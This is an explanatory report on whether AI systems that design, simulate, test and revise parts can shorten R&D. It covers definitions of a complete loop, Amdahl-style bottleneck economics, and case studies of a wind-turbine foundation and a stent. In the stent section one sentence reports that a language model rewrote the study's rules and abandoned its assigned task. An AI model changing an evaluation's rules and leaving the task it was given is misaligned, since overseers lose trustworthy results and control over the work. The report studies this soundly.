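# Whether AI systems that design, simulate, test and revise can shorten R&amp;D, and what evidence would show a complete loop

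## The design-test-revise cycle and what a complete loop is

Research and development (R&D) turns a need or an idea into something that works, such as a machine part, a chip, a drug or a program. The first attempt rarely succeeds, so engineers and scientists propose a design, test it, find out what is wrong and change it, usually several times. In *Engineering Design Process Flow Chart*, Orr sets out this cycle for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory as a series of steps from identifying the problem to testing a prototype, with building and testing repeated until a solution is found.

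AI systems now do parts of this cycle. Some generate shapes or molecules, some run the software that predicts how a design will behave, and some choose the next laboratory experiment. This has led to large claims about time savings. Grosser (2025), in *The Intelligent Workflow*, a paper for MIT's Mobility Initiative, describes the engineering cycle as shrinking "from months to minutes". Whether that holds for a given project depends on which parts of the cycle the AI did and how the design performed in physical tests.

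### One bracket, from requirement to acceptance

Suppose a van maker needs a steel bracket to attach an air compressor to a van's frame. The work starts with a requirement that the bracket carry a 12 kg compressor, weigh at most 600 g and survive two million shakes on a vibration table. An engineer proposes a folded plate with four bolt holes. Before anyone cuts metal, a simulation divides the drawn shape into thousands of small blocks and calculates the stress in each. The highest calculated stress is well below what the steel can bear, so the workshop makes three prototypes and a technician tests them on the table. Two of them crack along the fold after 400,000 shakes.

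The engineer then diagnoses the failure. The fold may be too tight, the steel may come from a bad batch, the technician may have overtightened the bolts, or the table may have shaken harder than its dial showed. The engineer cuts through a crack and finds that the bending tool stretched the plate thin at the fold and left a scratch there. The simulation had assumed an even plate with no scratches. The revision is a wider fold and a polished tool. Three new brackets, at 580 g each, survive two million shakes. This meets the requirement as written at the start, so the van maker accepts the bracket.

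A simulator is software that predicts how a design will behave, always with some error. NASA's engineering handbook defines a model as a mathematical representation of reality and a simulation as the manipulation of a model, so a simulation cannot reveal a scratch that the model leaves out. A physical test is a measurement on the built object, material, reaction or patient. Engineers sometimes accept a part on calculation alone, and NASA lists analysis alongside test, inspection and demonstration as ways to confirm that a product meets its requirements. This is legitimate, but it relies on a prediction of how the part will behave instead of a measurement, such as one from a vibration test.

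An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems in chemistry, describes how a large language model usually interprets the goal, breaks it into actions, calls tools, reads the results and revises its plan. For the bracket, the tools might be a drawing program, the simulator and a machine shop's ordering page. A baseline is the method, team or earlier result that the AI system's speed or quality is compared with. Here it could be the engineer who drew the folded plate.

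### Three claims that announcements merge

The claim "AI designed our bracket in a day" can mean that the AI did one step well, that it did the whole loop, or that the project finished sooner. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

An AI model might take an hour to propose a van bracket that is a third lighter than the engineer's and passes its vibration test at the first attempt. The model would have done one step very well, but if people did everything else and the vibration table had a six-week queue, the van would go on sale on the same day as it would have without the model.

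At another company, an agent receives only the requirement. It draws a bracket, orders it, books the test, reads the crack report and tries again, nine times, until one passes. The AI performed the whole loop without help, but it did so badly, since a competent engineer would have needed two attempts and half the calendar time.

Another company has its bracket ready in half the usual time because management bought a second vibration table. The company also owns an AI design tool, but the engineers rejected the tool's proposals.

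Published work supports keeping these separate. Li and colleagues note that a highly accurate predictor of molecular properties can rank lowest on their autonomy scale because it neither chooses nor carries out the next action, while a system authorized to run physical experiments may run them unreliably. Autonomy also varies within a single project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open language model, rates the AI's independence task by task. It places running and monitoring experiments at the level where AI plans, executes and iterates within limits that people set, two levels above designing the model's architecture. The report adds that its levels describe autonomy, not productivity or quality.

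Showing that an AI performed a step well requires a comparison. *Closed-Loop Design Execution* (2026), a chapter of a Harvard engineering textbook, reports a small experiment on the shape of a grid of arithmetic units inside an AI chip. The plan fixed the score, the number of simulator runs and the margin for success before the run, and required a new shape to beat the existing 32-by-32 grid by 1 percent. A language model proposed three shapes and a simple sorting rule proposed three. Both lists had the same best shape, a 16-by-64 grid, which only equalled the existing one. The model's explanation of why that shape should do well failed a separate check. One set of proposals is weak evidence about the model in general, but without the sorting rule a reader might have credited the AI with finding a competitive design. The chapter therefore judges the design, the AI's contribution, the explanation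 and the point at which the study stopped separately.

Grosser's paper shows how easily the claims are confused. It describes AI systems that generate a design, simulate it, check it against constraints and iterate without people. Every step of that loop happens on a computer. The paper also warns of a "verification gap", in which a generated shape satisfies the visible constraints but violates hidden ones, such as fatigue resistance. This is roughly what happened to the van bracket.

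### What makes a loop complete

A design loop is the repeated cycle of proposing a design, evaluating it, diagnosing what is wrong and revising it. In a complete loop, the AI system does every step, including revision after real tests, until the design meets a requirement fixed in advance. People set the goal and do only declared manual work.

The requirement has to be fixed in advance because otherwise someone could make a cracked bracket pass by lowering the requirement to 400,000 shakes after the test, instead of improving the bracket.

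"Declared manual work" covers physical tasks that a person does on the agent's instruction and that the developers can list, such as bolting a bracket to the table. If the technician notices that the agent chose the wrong bolts and swaps them, that is a human intervention, meaning any decision, repair or change that a person makes after the goal was set. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, give an example of honest declaration. Their automated chemical reactor could run continuously for a month, but one ingredient spoiled within two days and someone had to prepare a fresh batch. They report an unassisted running time of two days and an assisted running time of up to a month.

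"Closed loop" is the more common term, but it has no settled meaning. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) uses it for a loop in which the feedback comes from physics software and written design codes. Volk and Abolhasani apply it to laboratories where nobody helps run, reset, measure or choose experiments. They call a system "piecewise" if a person carries the data between the algorithm and the equipment, and "semi-closed-loop" if a person only resets the apparatus or takes some measurements.

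Li and colleagues look instead for mandatory human gates, points at which ordinary work cannot continue until a person steps in. A compulsory check of the procedure before the machine runs it counts as a gate, but watching the system or keeping a hand near the emergency stop does not. To reach their physical level, an agent must use feedback from an experiment but does not have to run another one. They reserve the word "iterative" for systems in which a measured result determines the next experiment. A complete loop needs iterative feedback and a requirement that defines when the system has finished.

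### Revision after a failed test

Revision after a failed physical test is the hardest step to show. If the first prototype passes, the system has no chance to show that it can recover, and a developer who wants to publish a success has little reason to look for a failure. In some fields, though, failures are common. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of respondents on chip projects reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. The survey had 320 participants from such projects, so it is a rough measure, but nearly all chip teams evidently revise after a real test.

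The bigger difficulty is diagnosis. If a design passes in the simulator but fails on the table, the simulator left something out or got something wrong, and running the same simulation again will not reveal what. The search for the cause can extend to materials and assembly, as it did with the cracked "rib feet" of the Airbus A380, the brackets that join the wing's internal ribs to its skin. *Airworthiness Directive 2012-0114* (2012), issued by the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, records that an unscheduled inspection of one aircraft found the cracks. Airbus traced one type of crack to the choice of alloy combined with the way fasteners fitted into their holes, FlightGlobal reported. Another type came from assembly, where workers were pulling wing skins into place across gaps of 1.5 to 2 mm when the designers had expected 0.5 mm. The permanent fix under consideration involved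 a different alloy, thicker feet, about 89 kg of extra weight and a change to the assembly process.

Twelve years later the subject was open again. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2024-0087* (2024) describes a growing number of cracks in rib feet made of the same alloy. Investigators linked this pattern to long periods of parking, and finally to hydrogen from the environment making the metal brittle. Both explanations can be right, but engineers could not have found either one just by redrawing the bracket.

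A test may also fail for reasons unrelated to the design. *AI for Science in Space* (2026), a review of automated experiments, separates valid negative results, unreliable measurements and equipment faults, because each requires a different response. If the van bracket cracked because the vibration table was faulty, redesigning the bracket would be a mistake. The review also distinguishes detecting a fault from recovering from it. When the drill feed on the Mars rover Curiosity stalled, engineers on Earth had to devise a new way of drilling, and the rover took its next sample 521 Martian days after the stall.

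Current agents are weak at this kind of reasoning, at least in computer-based research. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that they tend to reduce the record of a failed experiment to a single guess about the cause and then make small local repairs. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which examined eight systems on 100 research tasks, attributes their failures to an inability to check what they produced against what they found and to act when the two disagree. An engineer who quietly supplies the right diagnosis can therefore make a loop that would have failed appear complete, and the final design will not show that the engineer helped.

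### When the product is software

For software, running the program is the real test. Reeves (1992) argued in *What Is Software Design?* that source code is the only software document that qualifies as an engineering design, equivalent to the drawings sent to a factory. "Manufacturing" is then the automatic step that turns code into a working program, which an agent can repeat many times at little cost. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes how programmers now build such cycles around coding agents. In these cycles, each run ends when it meets a condition that a machine can check, something other than the agent that wrote the code verifies the result, and the developers specify when a person should step in.

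This is true only when the program is the product. A chip also begins as code that engineers can run in a simulator, but the product is the silicon, which they test later.

### Questions for each case

Six questions bring out what an AI system did and how much time it saved.

- Who set the goal, and did it include a measurable requirement before the first proposal?
- Who proposed the design? If people picked the best of fifty AI proposals, the picking was a human intervention.
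- What was the test: a simulator, a physical measurement or a running program?
- Who diagnosed the failures and revised the design?
- When did the clock start and stop? Cycle time is calendar time from a stated start to a stated finish.
- What was the baseline?

The time needed to make and test a part is easy to underestimate. *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2023) describes a NASA bracket for a telescope mirror, with a target mass of 0.2 kg and no natural vibration allowed below 100 Hz. Design software took one hour and 31 iterations, while human experts took two days and four iterations. Those times cover only the work up to a computer model. Machining adds three days, followed by inspection and qualification. For the same line of work, *Text-to-spaceship* (Holmes) reports under 48 hours from a list of requirements to machined parts, counted from when the engineers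 have worked out what the part must do. McClelland's slides also give a demonstrated time of under two weeks from known requirements to parts in hand.

The weight saving also depends on which human version is the baseline. The software's machinable bracket weighed 0.2 kg, about a quarter less than the 0.27 kg human version used for comparison in McClelland's summary. It was about two-thirds lighter than the human designer's first version (0.59 kg) and slightly heavier than the fourth (0.18 kg), which met both the mass target and the vibration requirement but could be neither machined nor printed.

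## Why automating the loop might or might not shorten development

Design software drew NASA's telescope bracket in an hour, and machining it then took three days. Faster design shortens a project only if design was taking up much of the schedule, or if better designs reduce later work.

### How AI could save time

An AI system can speed up each round of the design loop. Conventional simulation is accurate but slow. A surrogate model, a neural network trained on earlier simulations or measurements, estimates the same result in moments, so an engineer can move a bracket's edge and watch the predicted stress change. Grosser rates the accuracy of such surrogates as "variable" and recommends them for early screening and conventional simulation for the final check.

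Good predictions can also reduce the number of prototypes, though by how much depends on the simulator's error. Grosser's example is a battery electrolyte for General Motors. In less than three months, its developers found the formula on a computer, then made and tested the electrolyte. It works fully at −90 °C, compared with −20 °C for the industry's previous best. Grosser gives no baseline for the development time, so it is unclear how much time the computer search saved.

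An agent can work on many designs at once. A human team might draw two van brackets, while the agent draws and simulates a thousand and sends the best ten to the workshop together. This saves rounds of testing if the team learns as much from one batch as from several tests in a row. Often the team learns less, because a later test can build on the results of an earlier one. For example, if ten van brackets had been made together, the bending tool that scratched the first one would have scratched them all.

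Much of a project's duration is waiting time. A designer sends a drawing to a stress analyst who is busy until next week, and then a machining expert asks for a change that sends the drawing back to the start. An agent that runs all the tools itself avoids these handovers. It can also work all 168 hours of the week, while an engineer works about 40. That gives the agent about four times as many working hours, which helps even if it works no faster.

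These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for their combined effect is thin. Grosser drew mainly on interviews with engineers, founders and managers, which show what informed people expect. The chief technology officer of Neural Concept, which sells surrogate models, writes in TechRadar's *The new engineering playbook* that most engineering teams struggle to show any measurable impact from their AI tools and that many projects stall at the pilot stage.

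### Rounds and fixed time

A simple model separates the ways of saving time:

total time = fixed time + number of iterations × time per iteration

Fixed time covers work that happens once, such as agreeing the requirements, building the production tools and getting final approval. Suppose a company needs ten six-week rounds to develop a pump, but only four five-week rounds with AI. The rounds then take 20 weeks instead of 60. If the fixed work takes another 20 weeks either way, the whole project drops from 80 weeks to 40.

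Most of that saving comes from needing fewer rounds. Four rounds at the old pace of six weeks would cut the project to 44 weeks, while ten rounds of five weeks would cut it only to 70. For this pump, an AI system that predicts failures well would save far more time than one that draws quickly, because the workshop and the test rig account for most of each round.

Shortening each round can also increase the number of rounds. If engineers rely on a fast but inaccurate surrogate, each round might take five weeks instead of six, but more prototypes will fail. If the project then needs thirteen rounds instead of ten, it takes 65 weeks instead of 60. Developing designs in parallel can reduce the number of rounds but lengthen each one when the test rig is already busy, because every extra candidate has to wait for it.

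### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made a related argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. It applies to any job in which only one part gets faster.

Let the original job take one unit of time, and let p be the share of that time spent on the part that speeds up. The rest, 1 − p, stays as it was. If the faster part runs s times as fast, it now takes p/s, so the new total is (1 − p) + p/s. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

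S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If design and simulation fill 40 percent of a 36-month project, they take 14.4 months. A tenfold speed-up cuts that to 1.44 months. The other 21.6 months remain, so the project takes about 23 months, and the overall speed-up, S, is about 1.56. Even if design and simulation took no time, the project would still take 21.6 months, only about six weeks less than with the tenfold speed-up.

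The share p matters much more than the speed s once s is large, as the same project shows with two different shares:

| Speed-up of design and simulation | Project length if they fill 40% of the time | Project length if they fill 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 28.8 months | 19.8 months |
| 10 times | 23.0 months | 6.8 months |
| 100 times | 21.7 months | 3.9 months |
| Infinite | 21.6 months | 3.6 months |

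The law assumes that the steps follow one another and that the rest of the work stays the same. If steps overlap, only the longest chain of dependent steps determines the finish date, and speeding up work outside that chain does not bring that date forward. The rest of the work may also change, because better simulation may remove the need for two of the prototypes and so shorten the slow part. The 21.6-month floor is therefore a limit on what faster design can do by itself.

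The share p also varies by field. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that testing a drug or a chip requires physical processes, whereas almost every stage of software development happens on a computer, so p is close to one for software. Speed-ups measured in AI research are therefore weak evidence of how much automation would shorten the development of a pump.

### The case for large gains

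Prometheus, an AI company that Jeff Bezos runs with the former Google X executive Vik Bajaj, aims to build an "artificial general engineer". In an interview for *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things* (Hoffman, 2026), Bezos described turning a job that takes 100 engineers ten years into one that takes ten engineers one year. That would cut labour a hundredfold and calendar time tenfold. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold cut in calendar time is possible only if steps that AI can speed up or remove take up at least 90 percent of the original ten years.

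Prometheus hopes to reach such a share by moving physical trial and error onto the computer, according to Financial Express' *Jeff Bezos returns from retirement to build an Artificial General Engineer*. In the iteration model, the company is trying to cut the number of physical rounds. The obstacle is data, because the internet has no equivalent collection of precise blueprints, metal stresses and factory measurements for a model to learn from.

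On 17 November 2026, Bezos said that the company's system designs analog chips, radio equipment or valves in 12 hours, work that used to take teams of 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months, according to *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*, a Chinese profile of the company (宇航猿, 2026). Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, is testing the tools privately on two projects. Going from nine months to 12 hours would make design about 550 times faster, but the claim doesn't cover the rest of development. If a valve took nine months to design and another nine to prototype, test and approve, the whole project would go from 18 months to about nine, making it about twice as fast.

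Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a more detailed argument about biology in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. These copies would direct experiments as well as analyse data. He guesses that they could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

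Amodei bases this guess on how biology has advanced. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and these discoveries are often new tools for measuring or changing living things. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill is scarce. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a part of bacterial immune systems, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. These are good reasons to think that more talent would produce more ideas, but weaker evidence about how fast anyone could test those ideas.

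Amodei accepts this limit and is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one. Cells grow at a fixed speed, which sets a minimum time for each iteration, and researchers must repeat experiments an "irreducible" number of times to learn what nobody could have deduced. His way around this is to run many projects at once. A field with ten times as many projects can make ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each project takes as long as before. So the forecast could come true without a tenfold cut in the development time of any one drug or instrument.

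### The case for bottlenecks

Economists have worked out what happens when AI becomes extremely good at some research tasks and leaves others unchanged. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that all matter, and asks how much more progress a fixed budget buys. If machines account for a share x of research spending and become λ times as productive, progress speeds up by

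η = (1 − x + x·λ^(−b))^(−1/b)

Here b, a number between zero and one, measures the strength of the bottlenecks. When b is one, doing more of one task cannot make up for doing less of another, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law with shares of money in place of shares of time. When b is lower, a laboratory can partly compensate, for example by running many cheap simulations so that it needs somewhat fewer expensive tests.

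In his main example, Jones sets b to one half and x to one third, roughly the share of R&D spending not spent on labour. Infinitely productive machines would then multiply the rate of progress by 2.25, whereas Amdahl's law would give 1.5. But much of that third is spent on microscopes, particle accelerators, buildings and materials. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, the multiple falls to 1.44.

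With infinitely good machines, automating a quarter of the research tasks that people do now would allow at most a fourfold increase in progress, while automating 90 percent would allow a 225-fold increase. Jones concludes that gains could be enormous in pure mathematics or software but perhaps modest where experiments make up much of the work. The model measures progress per dollar, so it does not directly predict when a project will finish, but the same unautomated steps limit progress per dollar and delay completion.

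Charles Jones, another economist, calls these steps "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer does arithmetic quickly, but someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test. In slides for a talk of the same name, Jones compares a business to a chain of 20 links, where making 17 of them infinitely strong has only a modest effect.

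In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the idea to the whole US economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, and they calculate that making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise it by 18 percent. If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in their simulation are just 13 percent above the existing trend in 2060. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

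These results depend heavily on how soon AI takes over the remaining tasks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects earlier automation, and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the wider disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. National output is a poor guide to a single project, because a company could halve a pump's development time without visibly affecting GDP.

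In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI go through 14 tasks in a US government description of medical scientists' work. They judge that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of the tasks, but for only one of the five most important. The classification is rough. Some of the tasks they mark as needing more than abstract reasoning, such as planning studies, now look feasible for AI agents, though preparing tissue samples still requires human hands or a robot.

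Erdil and Barnett think AI could eventually raise economic growth to ten times today's rate or more, but mainly by automating ordinary work rather than R&D, because R&D has accounted for only about 20 percent of US labour productivity growth since 1988. This suggests that shortening a development project also requires faster machine shops, suppliers and test laboratories.

Another reason for caution is that progress may become harder. Benjamin Jones cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) as evidence that the early gains from a burst of AI capability would fade, both in the economy and in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Jones and Tonetti use the same work to calibrate their model, in which research needs eight times the resources each time the stock of ideas doubles to keep ideas growing at the same percentage rate. Charles Jones (2025)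 compares this to the Red Queen, who must run faster and faster to stay in the same place, and adds that AI could help with the running. AI might therefore make research much more productive without shortening the time it takes to develop the next generation of chips.

### Whether the bottlenecks can go too

A step that takes a fixed time in today's project may not always take that long. At 20 shakes a second, the van bracket's two million shakes take about 28 hours, but the queue for the vibration table is six weeks. A second table would shorten that queue. Separating the time the physics requires from the time the part spends in a queue helps show whether a step is a hard limit.

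Amodei expects AI to get around many limits in the long run, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a response on the forum LessWrong, goes further and expresses doubt that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be removed. That is a fair point about what is possible, but it gives no reason to expect the bottlenecks to be removed in time for a particular project, which has to use the test laboratories that exist when it starts.

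Historical evidence supports both sides. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the US private sector would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth. By this estimate, growth came mostly from moving more tasks to machines, which is how one would remove weak links. The figure is uncertain because the method relies on ChatGPT's estimates of when tasks became automated, and it falls to 57 percent under a different assumption about how easily tasks substitute for one another. This automation also took more than 70 years. Erdil and Barnett argue that decades of better programming tools and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research without dramatically accelerating it.

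AI could make the process much faster this time. Forethought, a research organisation, has described an "industrial explosion" in which AI and robots build more factories and more robots. If that happened, machine shops and test rigs would multiply along with the designs, but new limits would still appear. Bayesian Investor expects the bottlenecks after 2030 to be mostly things like energy instead of human labour. Grosser sees an earlier bottleneck inside engineering departments, where generating designs becomes easy and choosing among them becomes the hard part.

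### Shorter projects or more ambitious ones

Companies can also use the time they save to run more rounds instead of finishing sooner. If a round takes three weeks instead of six, the pump maker can finish ten rounds in 30 weeks, or run twenty in the original 60 weeks and sell a better pump. Bezos told Hoffman that faster engineering would mean "way more things built", which could happen even if some products took as long as before.

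In aircraft development, better tools appear to have made more complex products possible without shortening schedules. Grosser cites an industry estimate that the amount of software in an aircraft has doubled roughly every four years for decades, which multiplies it by 32 over 20 years. Development times grew only modestly over the same period, so better tools evidently absorbed a great deal of extra work. Measuring development time alone would miss this benefit, even though engineers could not have built the newer aircraft with the old tools.

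## Structural parts redesigned in simulation

Structural engineers do much of their testing on a computer, so an AI system can propose, check and revise a structure many times before anyone builds it. Two teams tried this on difficult parts in 2026. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, from a group based at Zhejiang University, describes an AI system that designed a floating foundation for an offshore wind turbine. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had a language model reshape a stent, a small metal tube that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. Both designs did better in simulation than the ones they started from or were compared with, but neither team built its design.

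### How a finite-element simulation works

An engineer can calculate by hand how far a straight beam bends, but not how a curved part with holes in it deforms. Finite-element simulation, the method behind the van bracket's stress check, divides such a part into small blocks called elements. Each element is simple enough that a short formula links the forces at its corners to how far those corners move. Neighbouring elements share corners, and the forces at every corner must balance, which gives one large set of equations. The software solves these to find how far each corner moves, then calculates the strain in each element (how much the material has stretched or squashed) and the stress (the force per unit of area).

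For a stiff part under a light load, this can take less than a second. The stent takes much longer. A balloon pushes it open until its metal bends permanently, and its resistance changes as it opens, so the software has to apply the load in small steps and solve the equations again at each one. With about 37,000 elements, one expansion takes around two hours on one processor core.

The simulation's result also depends on the element size, metal properties, loads and supports that someone chooses beforehand. If the elements are too large, for example, they can average out a sharp peak in stress at the point where the part would crack.

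### The wind-turbine foundation

The Zhejiang system, called The AI Engineer, uses a language model to run conventional engineering software. The model first turns written requirements, such as the sea conditions at the site and the relevant safety rules, into a structured specification. The system then marks out the space the foundation may occupy and divides it into elements.

The next step is topology optimisation, which determines where the material should go. The software calculates how much load each element carries, removes elements that carry little and adds material back around those that carry a lot. It repeats this many times until only a skeleton remains. The system then widens the skeleton to suit a 20 MW turbine while keeping its depth in the water the same. As a first guess, the width grows with the square root of the turbine's power, so four times the power needs twice the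 width.

A second optimiser then adjusts the diameter and wall thickness of each tube to use as little steel as possible. The platform's average tilt in operation must not exceed 5 degrees, the steel must stay within its strength and fatigue limits, and the structure must not resonate with the turning rotor. Full simulations of wind, waves, structure and turbine controls are too slow to run for every set of dimensions, so this optimiser uses faster approximations, and the system evaluates the result with the full simulations.

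When the mesh of elements breaks down, a solver stops, or a design exceeds a limit, the system chooses from a fixed list of corrections. It can rebuild part of the mesh, apply the load in smaller steps, change the dimensions, or go back to an earlier stage. The developers therefore supplied much of the diagnosis in advance.

The loop stops when the design meets all the engineering limits and passes review by a program called the Automated Reviewer. The program scores designs out of 100 for power capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life, with steel use and cost making up 55 percent of the total. To pass, a design needs at least 85 overall and 60 in each category. The review takes two to five minutes because the program applies a formula to existing results instead of running new simulations.

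The best design scored 91. It was compared with TuQiang, a 20 MW foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The AI design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with 278 for TuQiang, and would cost 18,197 yuan per kilowatt, compared with 19,800. Both savings are 8.1 percent, so the team may have estimated the cost by scaling it with the amount of steel, in which case the two savings are one result.

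The baseline has other complications. Construction of TuQiang began in May 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *世界最大の単体容量を持つ浮体式洋上風力発電実証プロジェクト「図強号」が建造開始* (2026), and its structure combines steel with concrete to save steel, so comparing steel alone leaves out the concrete. TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation also co-wrote the AI paper. The AI project could work from TuQiang's design data and site information, while the original team had no finished 20 MW design to learn from.

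The paper gives no cycle time for the AI system, so readers can't tell how much of TuQiang's two years the system would save. It reports that configuring the tools and calibrating the reviewer took about three person-months. The main results come from single simulation runs, and the team reports several acceptable candidates but not the share of attempts that succeeded.

### What "certifiable" meant

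The China Classification Society, which checks ships and offshore structures against safety rules, gave the AI design an Approval in Principle. This certificate confirms that a concept or preliminary design is feasible and meets the rules for that stage, but it does not cover the detailed design or a finished structure.

An expert panel from the society examined the drawings and calculations and asked three rounds of questions, first about stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme weather. The team answered with further analyses and design revisions. If people made those revisions, the loop did not produce all of the design that passed.

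Much work can follow this certificate. Dongfang Electric, another Chinese developer, received the same approval for a 17 MW floating foundation in September 2024, but the detailed design passed review only in summer 2026, after many more rounds of optimisation, according to Xinhua's *东方电气17兆瓦漂浮式风电浮体设计通过权威认证* (2026). For the Zhejiang foundation, people would still have to do the detailed design, plan the welds and inspections, and work out how a shipyard would lift the parts.

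The approval is too little evidence for the Zhejiang team's claim that its threshold of 85 predicts what a certifier will accept, because the team never submitted a design that scored below 85. The threshold is also set at the 90th percentile of reference projects that had already passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten approved projects would fail it. A score of 85 therefore identifies an unusually economical design, but it is a poor guide to the lowest score a design could have and still be approved.

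### The stent, the plate and the crown

Starostina and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, redesign their stent. The stent consists of rings of zigzag struts, and most of the strain occurs at the 60 bends, called crowns. The model had to reduce the strain in the most strained crowns without narrowing the opened stent, increasing how much it shortens as it expands, or using more metal. The researchers set the goal, the limits and a budget of 15 simulations before the run, and nobody intervened during it.

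In each round, the model submitted up to three designs, with reasons and predictions for each. Software then built the shapes, simulated them and returned the strain in every crown. The model could also write code to study the full results before proposing its next designs.

In the first round, the model tried three ideas. Longer struts cut the strain by 15 percent but left the opened stent too narrow. Widening the tips of the crowns increased the strain. Moving metal from the shoulders of the crowns to their tips cut it by 24 percent, so the model developed that idea further. Its best design, the thirteenth, had 32 percent less strain than the original. Earlier pilot sessions, which the researchers used to develop the loop, had reached a 26 percent reduction.

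The run took 35 hours from the first simulation to the last, cost $19 in model fees and used about 31 hours of processor time. These figures exclude the work people did beforehand to write the simulation, the scoring rules and a description of the stent's geometry with about 1,650 adjustable values. Each new part would need its own versions of all three. The model simplified the problem by giving whole groups of crowns the same shape, so most of its designs had between 27 and 40 distinct values.

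The main baseline was Tosca, a commercial program that improves a part by moving its surface in small steps. With the same number of simulations, Tosca reduced the strain by 10 percent and then stopped improving. When it started from a simple redesign that GPT-6 Astra had proposed in a single reply, it reduced the strain to 20 percent below that of the original stent. The model was therefore most useful for changing the stent's basic proportions, which Tosca cannot do. The researchers used Tosca's standard settings and accept that an expert might get better results with it. No engineer attempted the same task, so the experiment does not show whether the model was faster than a person.

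The researchers also tried two simpler problems, a single crown and a plate with a hole. One of the comparison methods was Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial.

| Part | Adjustable values | Simulations | Language models' improvement | Other methods' improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stent | About 1,650 | 15 | 32% (26% in the pilot sessions) | Tosca 10% |
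| Plate with a hole | Up to 26 | 15 | 27–47% over 12 runs | Tosca 36%, Bayesian optimisation 27% |
| Single crown | 4 | 13 | 10–22% in the nine full sessions | Bayesian optimisation 9–15% |

Four language models had three runs each on the plate, Tosca's own demonstration example, and nine of the 12 runs beat Tosca. Results on the crown were closer, because 13 simulations are enough for a conventional method to explore four values fairly well. Only one of the six language models met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was to beat the typical Bayesian result in two of three sessions.

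The crown sessions also failed often. Ten of the 20 ended early, mostly because they reached their spending limit, and improved the crown by at most 6 percent. In another session, the language model accepted a false objection to a formula, rewrote the study's rules and abandoned the official task.

Another experiment tested whether GPT-6 Astra was diagnosing the stent's problems or just applying general knowledge about stents. The researchers replayed part of the run with the strain results swapped between crowns, then asked the model to predict which crowns would be most strained in its next designs. Of its 18 predictions, 14 named crowns that were among the five most strained in the swapped results, and only one named a crown that was among the five in the real results. The model was evidently using the results it was given, but the test had only two repeats for each version, and some of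 the model's larger design changes did not follow the swapped data.

### How widely the ability extends

Simulation results also help language models design simpler parts. In *Physics-in-the-Loop*, Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a set of loads, supports and a permitted space, and asked them to write code for a part that would fit. The target was a safety factor between 2 and 5, meaning the metal could bear two to five times the highest calculated stress. With finite-element feedback, 49 of 83 designs (59 percent) hit the target, compared with 6 of 27 (22 percent) when the agents could judge only by appearance. Each iteration took about half a minute and cost between 2 and 20 US cents. The most common failures were parts that stuck out of the permitted space or consisted of disconnected pieces, mistakes that a human designer would rarely make.

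A model that does well at one kind of engineering may do badly at another. *Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 47 automatically scored tasks, from charging batteries to designing towers. GPT-5.4 had the best average rank and came first on about half the tasks, but last on all three structural ones. In longer runs with another model, improvements became rarer and smaller, and the tenth was typically about a tenth the size of the first. This suggests that a very fast loop will find most of its gains early.

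Results can also vary greatly between runs, which is a concern for the stent because GPT-6 Astra worked on it only twice. Song, Michalek and McComb (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Optimization for Simulation-Based Redesign*, ran a simulated battery-pack redesign 12,400 times. Overall, runs with a language model were as likely to have found a workable design after four simulations as runs with conventional methods were after 20. But asking the model which features of the old design to keep often made results worse. When the new vehicle needed a larger battery, this approach found a workable design in 27 percent of runs, compared with 61 percent for conventional optimisers that started from the old design.

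### Why the best simulated design looks too good

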